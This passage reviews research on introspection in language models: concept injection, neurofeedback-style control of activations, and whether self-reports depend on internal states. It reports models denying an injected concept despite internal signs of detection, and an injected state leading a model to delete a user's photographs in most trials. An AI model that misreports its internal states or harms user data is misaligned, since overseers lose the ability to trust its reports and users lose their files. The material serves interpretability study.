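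But when Lindsey injected the concept of bread while Claude Opus 4.1 was processing the sentence, before the inserted reply, the model was significantly more likely to accept the word as intentional. It sometimes also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey injected an unrelated concept to check whether any injection would have this effect. Injecting the concept of bread after the inserted word didn't reduce how often the model called the word an accident.

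While processing the sentence, the model computes activations that predict its reply. The timing suggests that, when asked about the reply later, the model checks the word against those activations instead of working out again what it would have said. If so, the earlier prediction plays the role of an intention, and the model can be wrong about it, as it is when the injection alters those activations.

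The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the network's layers, but the best layer for noticing an injected thought was about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms. Good performance on one test of self-knowledge may therefore not predict performance on another.

### Changing activations on request

Lindsey also asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". In every model tested, the activations for "aquariums" were stronger after an instruction to think about the word than after an instruction not to. In most models, they were above their normal level even after the instruction not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Merely mentioning the word, as in a statement that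 aquariums exist, had a much weaker effect or none. In Claude Opus 4.1, the activations faded by the last layer, so the word had almost no influence on what the model wrote.

The prompt clearly controls these activations, but it is less clear that the model controls them, except in the sense that its weights determine how it responds to the prompt. Lindsey acknowledges that the ability may not require introspection. A researcher could test for regulation by weakening the "aquariums" activations partway through the network and checking whether later layers restore them.

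Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed a method from neuroscience called *neurofeedback*, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. The researchers chose a direction in the model's activations and gave the model example sentences, each with a label showing whether its activations were high or low along that direction. The model then had to do one of three things:

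- predict the label of a new sentence
- write a sentence that would produce a given label
- shift its activations towards a given label while processing a sentence that someone else had chosen.

Models could do all three to some extent, especially when the direction had a clear meaning, such as whether the sentence described immoral behaviour. But the effect was much smaller in the third task than in the second. When a model writes its own sentence, it can change its activations indirectly, because a sentence about kindness produces activations associated with kindness, much as people can make themselves cry by thinking of a sad film.

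Singh and colleagues showed that the first task doesn't require access to activations. A simple program given only the input words, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels as well as the model did. When they chose a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the more common label.

Their objection applies less to the third task, since the activations did move in the requested direction. However, Lindsey suggests that this change may have been a by-product of the model preparing to write something like the examples. In that case, the model controls its activations only in the sense that a driver heading home controls the engine's temperature.

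### Asking for heads 70% of the time

Controlling a probability is different from controlling a particular output. Suppose someone asks a model to answer "heads" with probability 70% and "tails" with probability 30%. The sampling program supplies the randomness, so the network only has to give "heads" a probability of 0.7. The network can't succeed under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

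Suppose a language model is asked to answer "heads" 70% of the time. If each answer comes from a separate conversation, the model is an open-loop controller, because it can't see its other answers. If it gives "heads" a probability of 0.9, about 90 of 100 conversations will produce heads, and nothing will correct the error. In one long conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and write more tails after too many heads. It could even get the right proportions by repeating a fixed pattern of seven heads and three tails, although each answer would then be predictable. Testing whether the model can set its own probabilities therefore requires separate conversations or the token probabilities themselves.

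This may be difficult. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models given an open-ended prompt largely settle on a topic before writing the first token, whereas models without post-training remain uncertain. If the same thing happens with coin flips, the answers will favour one side more than requested.

To correct the proportions within a conversation, a model must keep track of what it has already written, and models may be bad at this too. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that DeepSeek-R1 can't detect the length of its own reasoning. How well a model can direct its writing also depends on which part of the text it is writing. Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) found that models follow instructions about wording far better in their final answers than in their reasoning.

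### A state that changes choices but not reports

An internal state can influence what a model does without influencing what it says about itself. Ferrara (2026) tested this in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, using an activation direction that other researchers had found by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of sadness, fear and other feelings. Ferrara added the direction while models worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The models could answer pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push, or nothing.

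The most important experimental control addressed Lindsey's third condition. A model might infer that something was wrong from the strange answers it had just written. Ferrara therefore also showed each model the same transcript without any injection, and counted only what the injected state contributed beyond the text.

Across 52,920 reports from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the state improved the reports by less than 2.5 percentage points in 106 of 108 conditions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, didn't name pain in any of 2,880 trials with an injection. Leaving the direction active during the question and answer made little difference. At about the strength used in the earlier research, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

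The state still had a large effect on behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with the sadness direction. The information was also available when the models gave their reports, since a probe could distinguish pain from sadness at that point with at least 98% accuracy. The models didn't use this information in their reports without training, but after training on 80 tasks, the smaller models could report the state correctly on every new task.

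"Pain" may not be the right name for the state. When models completed the phrase "I feel" under its influence, they often wrote words like "guilty" and "ashamed", but none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. The models might have failed to choose "pain" because the label didn't fit. But a poor label can't explain every failure, because in all 17,640 of its reports, Qwen2.5-32B without extra training answered that nothing had changed.

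A model may also partly detect an injected concept but deny that there was one. According to Ferrara, *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-32B denied that a concept had been injected, even though its activations contained signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. Counting only the written answers would lead us to conclude that the network had detected nothing.

### Reports that match a state without depending on it

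*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) describes an objection from Morris and Plunkett (2025) that applies to accurate reports. One part of a network might be in a certain state while another part separately computes what that state must be. The report would then be right every time without depending on the state it describes. The input text would be the common cause of the state and the report, as in the barometer example.

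In injection experiments, the researcher changes the model's internal state, leaves the text alone and finds that the report changes. This answers the objection for injected states but not for ordinary reports, because a report might depend on the state only when an injection has pushed the activations outside their natural range.

Ordinary reports are harder to test because the text and the weights together determine every activation. An outsider with a copy of the weights could calculate anything a model could discover by looking inward. Lindsey therefore favours a definition by Song and colleagues, which requires introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less.

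Geiping avoids some of these difficulties by training models to report internal quantities that anyone with access to the network can check. In some networks, each layer has many alternative blocks of weights, called *experts*, and sends each token through only a few of them. Geiping asks the model which expert a given layer ranked highest for a particular word. In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right one time in 256. Geiping also asks how uncertain the model was about the next token, or which token it ranked third.

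Geiping reports that models can learn to answer several kinds of question like these without losing other abilities. He compares this to *proprioception*, people's sense of where their limbs are. He argues that the training should use the model's current states because the weights keep changing, so stored answers would describe an earlier version of the network. The model could match those answers only by guessing from the text.

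This doesn't settle Morris and Plunkett's objection, since a network could learn to recalculate which expert it used instead of detecting it. Geiping deliberately leaves open how the information reaches the report. A researcher could test this by forcing a layer to use a different expert and checking whether the answer changes. The difference matters for control because a recalculated answer would be wrong whenever something had disturbed the network, which is when a regulator most needs a correct one.

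Singh and colleagues argue that a report that depends on a state may still not be introspective in the strong sense, which requires the model to *represent* the state as one of its own. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect injections reliably, but wouldn't represent anything about the network's states. Since a true monitor could give identical answers, researchers can't distinguish the two by behaviour alone and also need evidence about the network's internal organisation.

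Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. Under Lindsey's conditions, it counts as introspection if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't just turn the change into words. The two sides disagree partly about how much the word "introspection" should imply.

A system can control something without representing its own states. A thermostat controls a room's temperature using a reading of it, but has no representation of that reading. If one rule printed a warning when a network's activations were too large, and a second rule reduced the activations whenever the warning appeared, the two rules together would regulate the size of the activations, although neither would represent the network as having activations.
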